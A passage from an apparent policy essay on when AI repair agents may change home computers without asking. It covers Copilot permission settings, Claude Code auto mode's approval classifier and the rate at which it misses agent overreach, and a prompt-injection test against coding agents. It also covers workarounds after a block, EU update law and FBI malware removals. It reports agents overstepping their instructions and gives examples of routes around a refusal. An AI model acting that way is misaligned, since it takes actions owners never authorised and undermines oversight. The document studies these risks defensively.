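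The FDA is the harder part to replace. It can reject a plan whose tests are too weak and act against a maker that departs from an authorised plan. A laptop vendor that wrote and approved its own plan would have an interest in setting easy tests. A company's IT department could review the plan. A household would need an outside laboratory or a consumer organisation to review it, or at least published failure rates like those Abbott's patients had.

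Most households don't need an expert for each laptop repair and couldn't afford one. But the same fix can be harmless in one home and dangerous in another. If the father's laptop shows the readings from his mother's heart monitor, restarting it at night could endanger her. An assistant should therefore ask during setup whether anyone's health or safety depends on the device, and apply stricter rules if so.

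## What do AI agents on personal computers do without asking?

AI agents on personal computers already do a lot without asking, but mostly to documents, web pages and program code. Their makers are more cautious about letting them repair the computer itself. In November 2026, Microsoft showed its assistant, Copilot, diagnosing a fault on a Windows 11 PC. *Copilot is about to become Windows 11’s AI tech support* (Endicott, 2026) presented this as an alternative to searching support forums. *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'* (Allan, 2026) reports that the feature will work only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed to run AI models.

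According to press accounts, Copilot inspects the PC with the user's permission, and the user must then make the repair or at least confirm it. Copilot is at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale if the user has to make the repair, and at level 5 if the user only has to confirm it. The difference matters to a family that can't replace a printer driver by hand.

Microsoft's *Use the Copilot on Windows app to get PC insights* describes PC insights, an optional, experimental feature that answers questions such as "Is my printer online?" Copilot asks permission to read the information it needs, then explains what it finds. The user can allow access until the PC restarts or the app stops, always allow similar requests, or decline. PC insights can't fix faults, change settings, run troubleshooting steps or monitor the PC in the background.

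Most designs for repair agents let them read freely but require them to ask before changing anything. PC insights asks even before reading. This protects privacy, but a thorough diagnosis takes many readings, and someone who approves ten harmless ones may click "yes" out of habit when another tool proposes a change. Allowing access for the session avoids most of those prompts.

The privacy protection is also incomplete. Microsoft says it doesn't store the PC's system information or train AI models on it, but it may train models on conversations, including Copilot's responses, depending on the user's settings. A response about a full disk could easily name the files that fill it, so owners who mind this may want to check that setting as well.

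### Scripts that repair and assistants that advise

Windows' older repair tools need less permission than Copilot does. Windows' critical troubleshooters automatically correct faults such as damaged settings that stop an essential service. Owners can't turn them off, even by choosing "Don't run any" for recommended repairs. If a home PC won't start, quick machine recovery can also repair it without waiting for approval.

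This arrangement makes sense because the older tools apply only fixes from a catalogue. It is harder to defend the lack of a setting to turn automatic repairs off. Windows keeps a history of these repairs, so an owner with unusual hardware can find out which one caused trouble but can't prevent the next repair.

Some PCs also have an AI tool that changes settings. Neowin's *Copilot can now access Windows settings to help you customize your PC* reported in October 2025 that Copilot only showed users where to find a setting, while a separate "settings agent" on Copilot+ PCs could change it for them. An owner who uses both may forget which one can change settings. Many Windows 7 users misunderstood a single update setting, so two assistants with different powers will probably confuse people too.

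### Copilot's setting for automatic actions

Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft offers as a preview to people with personal accounts, does tasks such as writing documents, sending email and managing files. By default, it asks before certain actions, including writing files. When the setting "Allow Cowork to take actions on your behalf" is on, Cowork may open browser tabs, take screenshots and interact with web pages without asking (Brink, 2026, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*).

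Whatever the setting, Cowork asks for approval or hands control back to the user for five kinds of action:

- Paying for something
- Submitting personal information to a website
- Sending messages or otherwise involving other people
- Altering an account, which includes deleting files
- Sensitive actions, such as health submissions and security changes

The list works well for office tasks, where security changes are unusual and a person should probably review them, but it would work badly for repairs. On the family laptop, the assistant would have to ask before clearing temporary files, and perhaps before installing a security patch, even though the risk of attack grows every hour the patch is delayed. The list also lets the assistant take screenshots without asking, which changes nothing on the computer but may capture a private message.

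According to Microsoft's *Use Cowork*, Cowork asks for approval by showing the user a preview, such as a draft email, or a summary of what it plans to do. It labels medium- and high-risk actions with their risk level. The user can approve the action, approve similar ones for the rest of the conversation, approve everything that is waiting, or cancel. The user can also stop or take over a browser task at any time.

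Limiting a standing approval to one conversation is a good idea because the approval expires even if the user forgets about it. "Approve All" is riskier because the user can miss one bad action among several good ones. Cancelling an action could also cause trouble in a repair, because Cowork skips that action and continues with the rest of the request. If the mother approved removing the new printer driver and then cancelled installing the old one, she would have no driver. A repair assistant should group such steps into one fix that the user approves or refuses as a whole.

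Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says users are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf. That is reasonable for an email the user has read, but for a driver repair it would make the owner responsible for a technical judgement that the vendor is much better able to check.

### Keeping agents in a contained space

An operating system can also protect the owner without asking them anything, by limiting what an agent can reach. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 Windows at the frontier of work* (2025) announced previews of a dedicated workspace for agents and of "agent connectors", intended to help agents operate safely. In 2026, Microsoft followed these with the Microsoft Execution Container, which Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* describes as a way to keep agents from causing damage across the operating system.

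Containment works better for tasks that need only a few files than for repairs, which often change drivers and settings for the whole computer. A contained agent could still read copies of the logs, work out a repair and try parts of it on a copy of the settings. Applying the repair to the real laptop would be a separate step with its own approval threshold.

### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

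Claude Code's auto mode is the most fully documented system for deciding what an agent may do without asking. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says Anthropic wanted an alternative to two bad habits, approving every permission prompt without reading it and turning the prompts off. Anthropic staff had seen agents delete shared work after misreading an instruction, copy an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and try to alter a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user intended.

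Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions and shows every change.
3. Everything else goes to an approval classifier. This includes typed commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

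The classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one adds little delay overall.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations because a plausible excuse could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

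Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and the file contents, it did worse on cases where the agent had overreached. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the chosen design, if the agent proposes to delete a particular job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

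The classifier has more than 20 standard rules for what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, leaks of private data, weakened security, the use of untrusted code or credentials, and changes to things shared with other people. A short list of exceptions permits routine work, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. Users can edit the rules and say which outside services they trust.

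The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action, and it interprets requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode blocks this. A household assistant would make the same mistake if it were told to "remove the old printer" and guessed which of two printers the owner meant.

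When an action is blocked, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, it stops.

Some actions stay blocked in auto mode even if the user asks. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies", which mainly cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies. Hard denies work like the "never" class for laptop fixes.

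### What the classifier misses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that overreached | 52 | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

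The slower stage removes most of the needless blocks but also allows some actions that the quick check had rightly stopped. Anthropic accepted these extra misses to reduce interruptions. A designer of medical software would probably accept more interruptions to reduce misses.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

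The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include overreaching that nobody noticed.

When overreach is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten that overreach and wrongly block about 40 others. That is tolerable in coding because a wrong block usually makes the agent retry only once and doesn't disturb the user.

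The classifier did better against the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester experiment, stopping 89% of them. Overreaching is harder to judge because the action often resembles what the user wanted. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks.

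In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for new sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would switch to the same default the next week. The published measurements apply only to Claude Code. People who use the other apps may keep their files in ordinary folders, without the version control that makes it safe for an agent to edit a programmer's project.

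Anthropic still advises people to review changes themselves when a mistake could seriously damage a live system. It says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who have turned off approval prompts, but arguably worse for people who read each request carefully.

### Codex and its automatic review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. The available comparison is one-sided because Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs tested 72 situations, ten times each, in which the agent read material containing hidden instructions to do something harmful. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% under Full Access, the less restricted mode.

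Automatic review therefore seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Codex. The test provides much less evidence about auto mode's classifier, which had almost nothing left to stop because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even with the permission checks turned off. Most of the gap between the products came from how well the models themselves resisted the attacks.

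The results may not describe Codex today. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and the test used a custom browser connection without the protections in either company's own browser connection. The test measured resistance to attackers. It didn't cover misdiagnosing a fault or doing more than the owner asked, which are more likely ways for a laptop assistant to go wrong.

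### Should one AI system approve another's actions?

One advantage of an approval classifier is that, unlike Anthropic's testers, it doesn't tire over a long session. It also responds quickly, so a fix needed at 3 a.m. doesn't have to wait until the owner wakes up. And it can check every action, including the many that a person would approve without checking or never see.

In the printer-driver example, these advantages could outweigh the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it catches 83% of bad fixes, blocks 0.4% of good ones and takes up none of the mother's time. Using it would then be worth 18.9 minutes per fix, compared with 17.9 for asking a careful approver and 14.8 for acting without any check.

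But a classifier can't consent for the owner, or detect a wish nobody has expressed, such as the son's wish to keep his game add-on. A more capable classifier would be better at identifying when it lacks such information, and could then pass the question to him.

The agent and the classifier that checks its actions may also make the same mistakes. In March 2026, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the same company had trained both. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps them from influencing its decision, but doesn't help if both models have learned the same wrong idea about what a command does. A model from another company might make different mistakes, and a plain rule, such as one against deleting the only backup, doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

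A classifier's error can affect many more homes than one tired person's approval of a bad fix. If a classifier treats "clean up my laptop" as permission to delete old photographs, it may approve the deletion in every home where someone uses those words. The vendor can correct the classifier for everyone at once, though, which isn't possible with mistakes people make when tired. Until then, staged rollouts of both new classifier versions and the fixes they approve would limit the damage.

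### When the agent can't finish without breaking a rule

A blocked agent may look for another way to reach the same result. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

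Anthropic similarly instructs its agent to look for a safer path after a block, but not to try to get around the refusal. A safer path can be hard to tell from a workaround. Suppose the classifier stops the laptop assistant from deleting the son's add-on. The assistant could take a safer path by suggesting that he turn the add-on off while he plays another game. Moving the add-on's files to a folder where the add-on can't find them would be a workaround, because it would stop working just as if the assistant had deleted it. A refusal should therefore cover the result as well as the particular command.

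If the assistant obeys a rule whose writers didn't foresee the situation, the printer may stay broken. For most home repairs, that harm is small and the owner can see it, while the harm from working around the rule may be large and hidden. If the assistant explains which rule prevented the repair, the owner can decide whether to change the rule or do the repair by hand.

A model may not follow a rule that its company taught it. Containers and classifiers provide a second layer of protection because they operate outside the agent. They are also needed for agents from companies that have no such rule.

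### What carries over from code to devices

Several of auto mode's rules would work on the family laptop with small changes.

| In Claude Code | On the family laptop |
|---|---|
| Edits inside the project go ahead because programmers can undo them | Fixes with a tested undo go ahead, such as returning to a driver that Windows has kept |
| Auto mode ignores a user's rule if it would allow almost any command | "Always allow repairs" doesn't cover commands that the agent composes |
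| The classifier checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them | The assistant checks for open documents before it restarts the laptop |
| Decisions go back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total | The assistant stops after one or two blocks, because a repair has few steps |

A programmer who takes over from auto mode can usually read the blocked commands, but the mother can't, so a list of them would be of little use to her. The assistant should instead leave the laptop as it is, tell her what is wrong and suggest someone who could help.

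Auto mode's strict reading of requests also needs adjusting for home use. Anthropic's classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, which makes sense among programmers discussing a plan. Someone at home who says "Can you fix that?" to a laptop almost certainly wants it fixed and would be exasperated to get an explanation instead, so the assistant should treat the words as a request.

The error rates carry over least well. Anthropic measured them on programmers' work, where an action is usually bad because it goes beyond what the user authorised. A driver rollback can be authorised and still be wrong because the real fault was a loose cable. Auto mode's classifier couldn't detect this, since it isn't given the error log that the agent read. If it blocked bad rollbacks no more often than good ones, using it in the printer example would be worth 14.7 minutes, slightly less than having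 no check.

Programmers can also catch such mistakes by testing the code before anyone relies on it. A repair assistant needs a similar check, such as printing a test page and restoring the newer driver if nothing comes out. To find out how well an approval classifier works for repairs, a vendor would need to try it on real faults from home computers and count wrong diagnoses separately from fixes the owner didn't want.

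## What does the law leave to the owner, and may a refusal be overridden?

The makers of AI agents have mostly written their own rules about when to ask the owner, but European law will soon set some of the rules for security updates. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include laptops, phones, routers, smart locks and most commercial software. Annex I, Part I, point 2(c) requires these products, where applicable, to install security updates automatically by default and within an appropriate time. Users must also get notice of available updates, a way to postpone them temporarily, and a clear and easy way to opt out.

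The Act therefore makes security patches automatic by default but lets owners refuse them. The maker's instructions must explain how to turn automatic patching off. A maker that breaks these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A phone maker could break them by leaving automatic patching off or by hiding the off switch.

Recital 56, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that makers should let users approve the download and installation as a final step. The sensible reading is that approval should be a setting the user can choose, since requiring it for every update would seem to contradict the automatic default. The mother could then leave the family laptop on automatic and set her own phone to wait for her approval. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create duties on their own, and the Annex doesn't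 mention an approval step. A maker that offers only notice, postponement and an opt-out therefore probably complies.

The same recital exempts products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, such as equipment for professional networks and factories, where an update could interrupt operations. Their makers must still tell users about vulnerabilities and supply patches without delay.

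The Act gives these choices to the "user", so it doesn't settle whether the mother or her son may turn off updates on the laptop they share. It also sets no expiry date for an opt-out, so it would allow a more lasting refusal than Windows' pause, which has to be renewed. *FAQs on the CRA*, by European Commission staff, explains that the maker isn't responsible under the Act if a user misses a patch by opting out. That divides responsibility fairly between maker and owner, but it doesn't protect other people whom the unpatched device may harm.

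### When the opt-out becomes a legal right

The opt-out rule applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and give a first warning within 24 hours. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 come under the other requirements, including the opt-out rule, only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The opt-out rule may therefore never apply to the family's current laptop.

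The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The law firm Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), describes the guidance as non-binding but expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed two clarifications in *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*. If a security update substantially modifies an older product, only the modified part must meet the new requirements, and a minor update doesn't automatically restart the maker's five-year duty to provide security support. They also help owners, because a maker that feared new obligations might have stopped patching old devices.

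The guidance leaves some details to technical standards. The EU had not yet formally recognised any standard under the Act by late July, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on an independent site about the Act. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline schedules more standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the opt-out rule applies. Makers may not know until then how regulators will judge whether an opt-out is "easy-to-use".

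### Patches without unwanted features

The Act also requires makers to provide new security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible, so that users don't have to accept new features to get the latest patches (Recital 57). Windows' monthly updates currently combine the two, so Microsoft may have to separate them for products the Act covers, or show why it can't.

*FAQs on the CRA* gives examples of when a security fix may come with other changes. If a smart home device checks security certificates incorrectly, the maker can correct the check without changing anything else, and should do only that. If a PDF reader has a dangerous flaw in the part that interprets files, the maker may need to replace that part with a stricter one, which could reject some files that used to open. The maker can ship the fix and the stricter behavior together because it can't separate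 them. A maker may also fix a flaw by disabling the feature that contains it.

Separation therefore helps the owner who dislikes a new menu. But if blocking older software really is the security fix, separation doesn't help the OnePlus hobbyist, who can avoid the restriction only by opting out and giving up the patch too.

### Is an AI-composed repair a security update?

The vendor's published patch is a security update even if an AI assistant selects and installs it. Rolling back a faulty printer driver isn't one, unless the driver also has a security flaw. It is harder to say whether an agent is making a security update when it finds a vulnerable file-sharing service on the laptop and writes its own commands to switch the service off.

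*FAQs on the CRA* gives some support for calling this a security update. It accepts several remedies for a vulnerability, including workarounds and instructions for disabling the affected feature. A vendor that supplies both the operating system and the agent could argue that the agent merely carries out those instructions.

The Act's other requirements are a poor fit for fixes that an agent writes itself. Makers must test their products' security regularly, distribute updates securely, send users relevant information with them, and normally publish a description of each flaw they have fixed. A vendor can do all this for a patch that goes to a million laptops, but not easily for commands that an agent wrote a minute ago for one laptop. The Act fits another company's agent even less well, because the duty to supply updates falls on the product's maker.

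The narrower reading is also better for owners. If composed repairs counted as security updates, the Act could favour installing them automatically even though nobody had tested them. If they don't count, point 2(f) becomes more important. It requires a product to protect its programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". It doesn't require a separate approval for each change, so a clear standing approval could be enough. An approval to "fix whatever you find" probably shouldn't be enough, because the owner can't tell what it authorises.

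The Commission could settle some of this. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that further guidance may cover how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act.

A repair agent is software, so its maker may also have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act lists programs that search for or remove malware as "important" products, which can face stricter checks before sale. The listing depends on a product's core function, so a general assistant that occasionally removes malware may avoid the stricter checks, even though it can delete just as much as a dedicated malware remover.

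### Consumer law and oversight of AI

EU consumer law divides responsibility similarly. Under the 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a seller must ensure that consumers receive the updates needed to keep a device working as the contract requires. Consumers may decline to install them. If they don't install an update within a reasonable time, the seller isn't liable for a fault caused solely by its absence, provided the seller explained the consequences and the failure to install it wasn't due to poor instructions.

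A companion directive on digital content and services restricts changes that go beyond keeping a product in working order. The contract must give a valid reason for the change, and the consumer must get clear notice and pay nothing extra. If the change makes the product more than slightly worse to use, the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days, unless the supplier lets them keep the old version. These rules would help someone whose subscription backup app dropped a feature. The directive generally doesn't cover software sold as part of a device, such as a phone's operating system, but owners most need a right to keep the old version of that kind of software.

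Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk uses include recruitment and some safety functions in regulated products and critical infrastructure. An assistant that repairs a family's laptop wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It also doesn't give a device's owner a veto, since the overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system.

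### Italy's fines on Apple and Samsung

An owner who agrees to an update may still have a legal complaint about it. In October 2018, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, fined Apple and Samsung over phone updates that the companies had pressed owners to install. AGCM found in *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018) that some of the updates had caused serious malfunctions and significantly reduced performance, which led people to replace their phones sooner.

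*Apple, Samsung fined over software updates slowing down phones* (Amante and Dave, 2018) reports that each company was fined €5 million, and that Apple was fined another €5 million for not telling customers clearly how to maintain and replace their batteries. An Italian administrative court upheld Apple's fine and later Samsung's (Lippiello and Zolea, 2021).

Apple released iOS 10.2.1 to fix unexpected shutdowns on some iPhones by limiting their performance when the battery was weak. AGCM objected that Apple hadn't warned owners that the update could slow their phones, according to bit-tech's *Samsung, Apple fined over treatment of older-generation smartphone customers* (2018). Many owners might have accepted a slower phone that stayed on, and others might have preferred to buy a new battery, but they couldn't choose without knowing about the trade-off.

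In the Samsung case, AGCM also noted the lack of alternatives, such as going back to the older software. A vendor that wants valid consent should therefore state the likely harm and, if it can, offer a way to undo the change. The vendor of an AI assistant should expect the same standard. If the assistant stops a laptop from overheating by halving its speed, the owner needs to know that before approving the fix, or at least while it can still be undone.

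### Entering a computer without permission

Criminal law protects owners from people who change their computers without authority. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A) makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the warrant request discussed below, quotes the statute's definition of damage, which covers anything that leaves data, software or a computer system less intact or less available. Removing the son's game add-on could meet that definition even if the laptop ran better afterwards.

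The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. To be authorised, a person needs either the right to control that kind of access or the consent of someone who has that right. So on the family laptop, the son's consent may not be enough for the assistant to open his father's files.

Vendors normally argue that the owner accepted their terms. That argument is weaker once the owner has explicitly turned off a class of fixes, because the vendor knows the owner doesn't want them. These offences depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are a poor fit for cases where an agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong program. In such cases the owner would more likely have a claim under contract or consumer law.

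The laws also limit what a well-meaning agent may do to other people's devices. If the family's assistant notices that a visitor's tablet is attacking the laptop, the family can have the assistant block the tablet from their Wi-Fi but can't authorise it to break into the tablet and clean it.

### Malware the FBI removed without asking

Governments can get permission from a court instead of the owner. In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program that organisations run on their own servers, to install web shells, which are scripts that let an outsider control a server. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March. Owners removed thousands of web shells over the following weeks, but hundreds remained at the end of the month.

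In April, the FBI removed the remaining web shells of one early hacking group from hundreds of computers in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* describes how agents copied the web shells, then sent a command through each one that made the server delete only that file. They didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, so an owner who did nothing could be attacked again. SecurityWeek reported that the owners didn't know about it at the time. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards by email, directly or through their internet providers.

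A later operation removed PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal files from Windows PCs. French police had gained access to the server that controlled this version, which had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions. Whenever an infected PC contacted the server, investigators asked for its internet address and, if the PC was in the United States, sent the command. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, they had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

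The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers that criminals have damaged in five or more judicial districts. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying but not deleting, and the FBI treated deletion as part of seizing the malware. The FBI obtained nine warrants. In the affidavit for the ninth, it asked for 14 days and did not seek permission to collect the contents of people's files or make other changes to their software.

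The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025 because the hackers might change the malware if they learned of the operation. It then planned to publish a notice on its website and ask internet providers to pass copies of the warrant to their customers, though some owners may never have seen either.

In other operations, the FBI changed settings as well as deleting files. Two in early 2024 targeted botnets (networks of hijacked devices) made up of home and office routers. Another was announced in April 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* reported that Russian military hackers had redirected routers' address look-ups to their own servers, which let them steal passwords from devices on the same network. The FBI restored the routers' settings and blocked the hackers' original way in, again without the owners'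 prior knowledge, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*.

| Operation | What the FBI changed | What owners still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, 2021 | Deleted web shells | Install the patches and look for other malware |
| KV Botnet routers, 2024 | Deleted malware and blocked its connections | Replace routers that no longer received patches |
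| Moobot routers, 2024 | Deleted malicious files and blocked remote management | Secure the router and take back full control |
| PlugX computers, 2024–25 | Deleted the malware | Keep their software updated to prevent reinfection |
| TP-Link routers, 2026 | Reset the look-up settings and blocked the hackers' way in | Update the router's software or replace an outdated router |

These operations are precedents for repair without consent, but not for overriding a refusal. The owners of the PlugX computers typically didn't know that their machines were infected, and some owners of Exchange servers seemed unable to remove the web shells. Nearly all of them would presumably have agreed to the repair. It is much easier to justify fixing a device whose owner doesn't know it is broken than one whose owner has refused the repair.

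### The argument for overriding a refusal

Suppose malware on the family laptop is sending infected messages to the son's classmates. The vendor has a tested removal tool, but the mother refuses to let the assistant run it because an earlier clean-up deleted some of her files. The argument for going ahead has three premises:

1. The infected device harms other people.
2. The fix is cheap and safe for its owner.
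3. Whoever applies the fix is accountable for it.

The argument resembles John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. It would therefore not justify removing malware that slows the laptop and affects nobody else. The argument also needs a fourth premise, that nothing less intrusive would stop the harm.

### Does the device harm other people?

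Some infected devices clearly endanger other people. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (November 2026) announced that the FBI and its partners had removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Criminals had used hijacked websites to infect other computers, then sold access to those computers to ransomware gangs. At least 44 US victims lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000. An owner who refused to clean such a server would have been exposing strangers to a serious crime.

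Much of the harm from PlugX fell on the infected computer's user, whose files the hackers could steal. But the malware also spread through USB drives, and the stolen files could contain other people's secrets. The hijacked routers of 2026 endangered everyone on their networks, including guests and employees who had no say in how the owner ran them.

The case for overriding a refusal is much weaker when a device is only unpatched. Suppose a forced fix breaks one laptop in 1,000 and each failure wastes 500 minutes, an average of half a minute per laptop. That loss is small compared with the harm done by a laptop that is already attacking people. But if the laptop has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being hijacked, the harm to others would have to exceed 5,000 minutes per hijacking to justify the same fix. Anyone who wants to override refusals of ordinary security updates would therefore need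 evidence about how often unpatched home devices harm others, since the danger to their owners isn't enough.

### Is the fix cheap and safe for the owner?

Deleting PlugX was close to an ideal fix. The files had no legitimate use on an ordinary PC, the deletion command was part of the malware, and the FBI had tested it. But the US Department of Justice doesn't give a failure rate. Even if none of the 4,258 removals failed, we could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. That limit is reassuring for home PCs but less so for a computer that runs hospital equipment.

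A very limited fix is safer but may not last. The FBI could delete a web shell from an Exchange server with little danger to the owner's email, but the flaw that had let the hackers in remained. Patching the server would have done more good but could also have broken more. The US Department of Justice warned that restarting a KV Botnet router without further protection would leave it open to reinfection. The department also said, as quoted in SecurityWeek, that the vast majority of those routers no longer received security patches. The lasting remedy for their owners was to buy a new router, which some people can't easily afford. A government that forced people to replace their routers should help pay for the new ones.

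The owner may also know something that makes a standard fix unsafe. A security researcher might keep malware on an isolated laptop to study it, or a laboratory might depend on an old program that the removal tool would delete. A refusal can alert the vendor to such cases, so whoever wants to override it should first ask why the owner refused. The mother refuses because she lost files before, and the vendor could address that by backing up her files.

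Forcing a fix on everyone also removes a protection against the vendor's mistakes. The Volvo owners who ignored the faulty camera update did not lose their brakes. If nobody can refuse an update, a fault in it can reach every device, so a forced fix needs a staged rollout even more than a voluntary one.

A repair written by an AI system would rarely meet this standard. The FBI could test one deletion command and describe each of its steps to a judge. If an agent wrote a different command for each computer, nobody could do the same. Only a tested fix from a catalogue should override a refusal, even if an AI system found the infection.

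### Who answers for a mistake?

The FBI had to tell a judge what it would change, how and for how long. This made it accountable, but only partly. The judge heard only from the government, and the affidavit was sealed until the operation ended. Owners could object only afterwards, and only if the notice reached them. Neither the affidavit nor the announcement of the PlugX operation mentions compensation for any computer the command damaged.

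A vendor doesn't need to persuade a judge before it sends an update. A state can fine the vendor later under consumer law, as Italy did, but the fine goes to the state and doesn't restore owners' lost photographs. An AI agent can't pay damages or answer to a court, so the company that supplies it would have to accept responsibility in advance, keep a record that outsiders can inspect, and compensate owners without making them prove exactly which command caused the damage.

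A vendor also has commercial reasons to exaggerate harm. If vendors could override an owner's refusal whenever they judged something dangerous, a printer maker might call a rival's ink cartridge a security risk and block it. Someone independent should therefore decide whether a device is harming others.

The FBI's record gives some support to the worry about precedent. In 2021, it deleted web shells but didn't patch the servers. In 2024, it changed routers' firewall rules, and by 2026 it was also resetting their look-up settings and closing the route the attackers had used. The trend isn't uniform, because the PlugX warrants were again limited to deleting malware. A court authorised each operation, but every success makes a slightly broader request easier to defend. A law setting out the permitted changes would be a firmer limit than the pattern of past warrants.

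### Would disconnecting the device be enough?

A disconnected device usually can't harm other people. The mother's internet provider could block the laptop's connection until she removed the malware. She could still choose whether to run the vendor's tool, take the laptop to a repair shop, or use it offline. Similarly, the law can keep a car with failing brakes off public roads without forcing the owner to accept a particular repair.

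Owning a laptop doesn't include a right to attack other people with it, so others may stop the attack. The best answer to the argument for overriding a refusal is that being allowed to stop the attack doesn't also entitle them to choose what happens to the owner's files and programs.

A narrower block is better if it works. According to the US Department of Justice, the FBI's Moobot operation reversibly blocked remote management of the routers until their owners could take back full control. Owners of the routers fixed in 2026 could also reverse the changes, through the settings page or with the reset button. In the PlugX case, the police could have kept control of the hackers' server and left the PCs alone, but they would have had to hold the server for as long as any PC remained infected, and the malware could still have spread by USB drive.

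Disconnecting a device can do more harm than repairing it. Losing the internet could stop someone from working or calling for help, while deleting a few malicious files might go unnoticed. A tested deletion with prompt notice may therefore be better when owners don't know about the infection and can't be reached in time. But an owner who has refused should get to choose between a repair and a disconnection.

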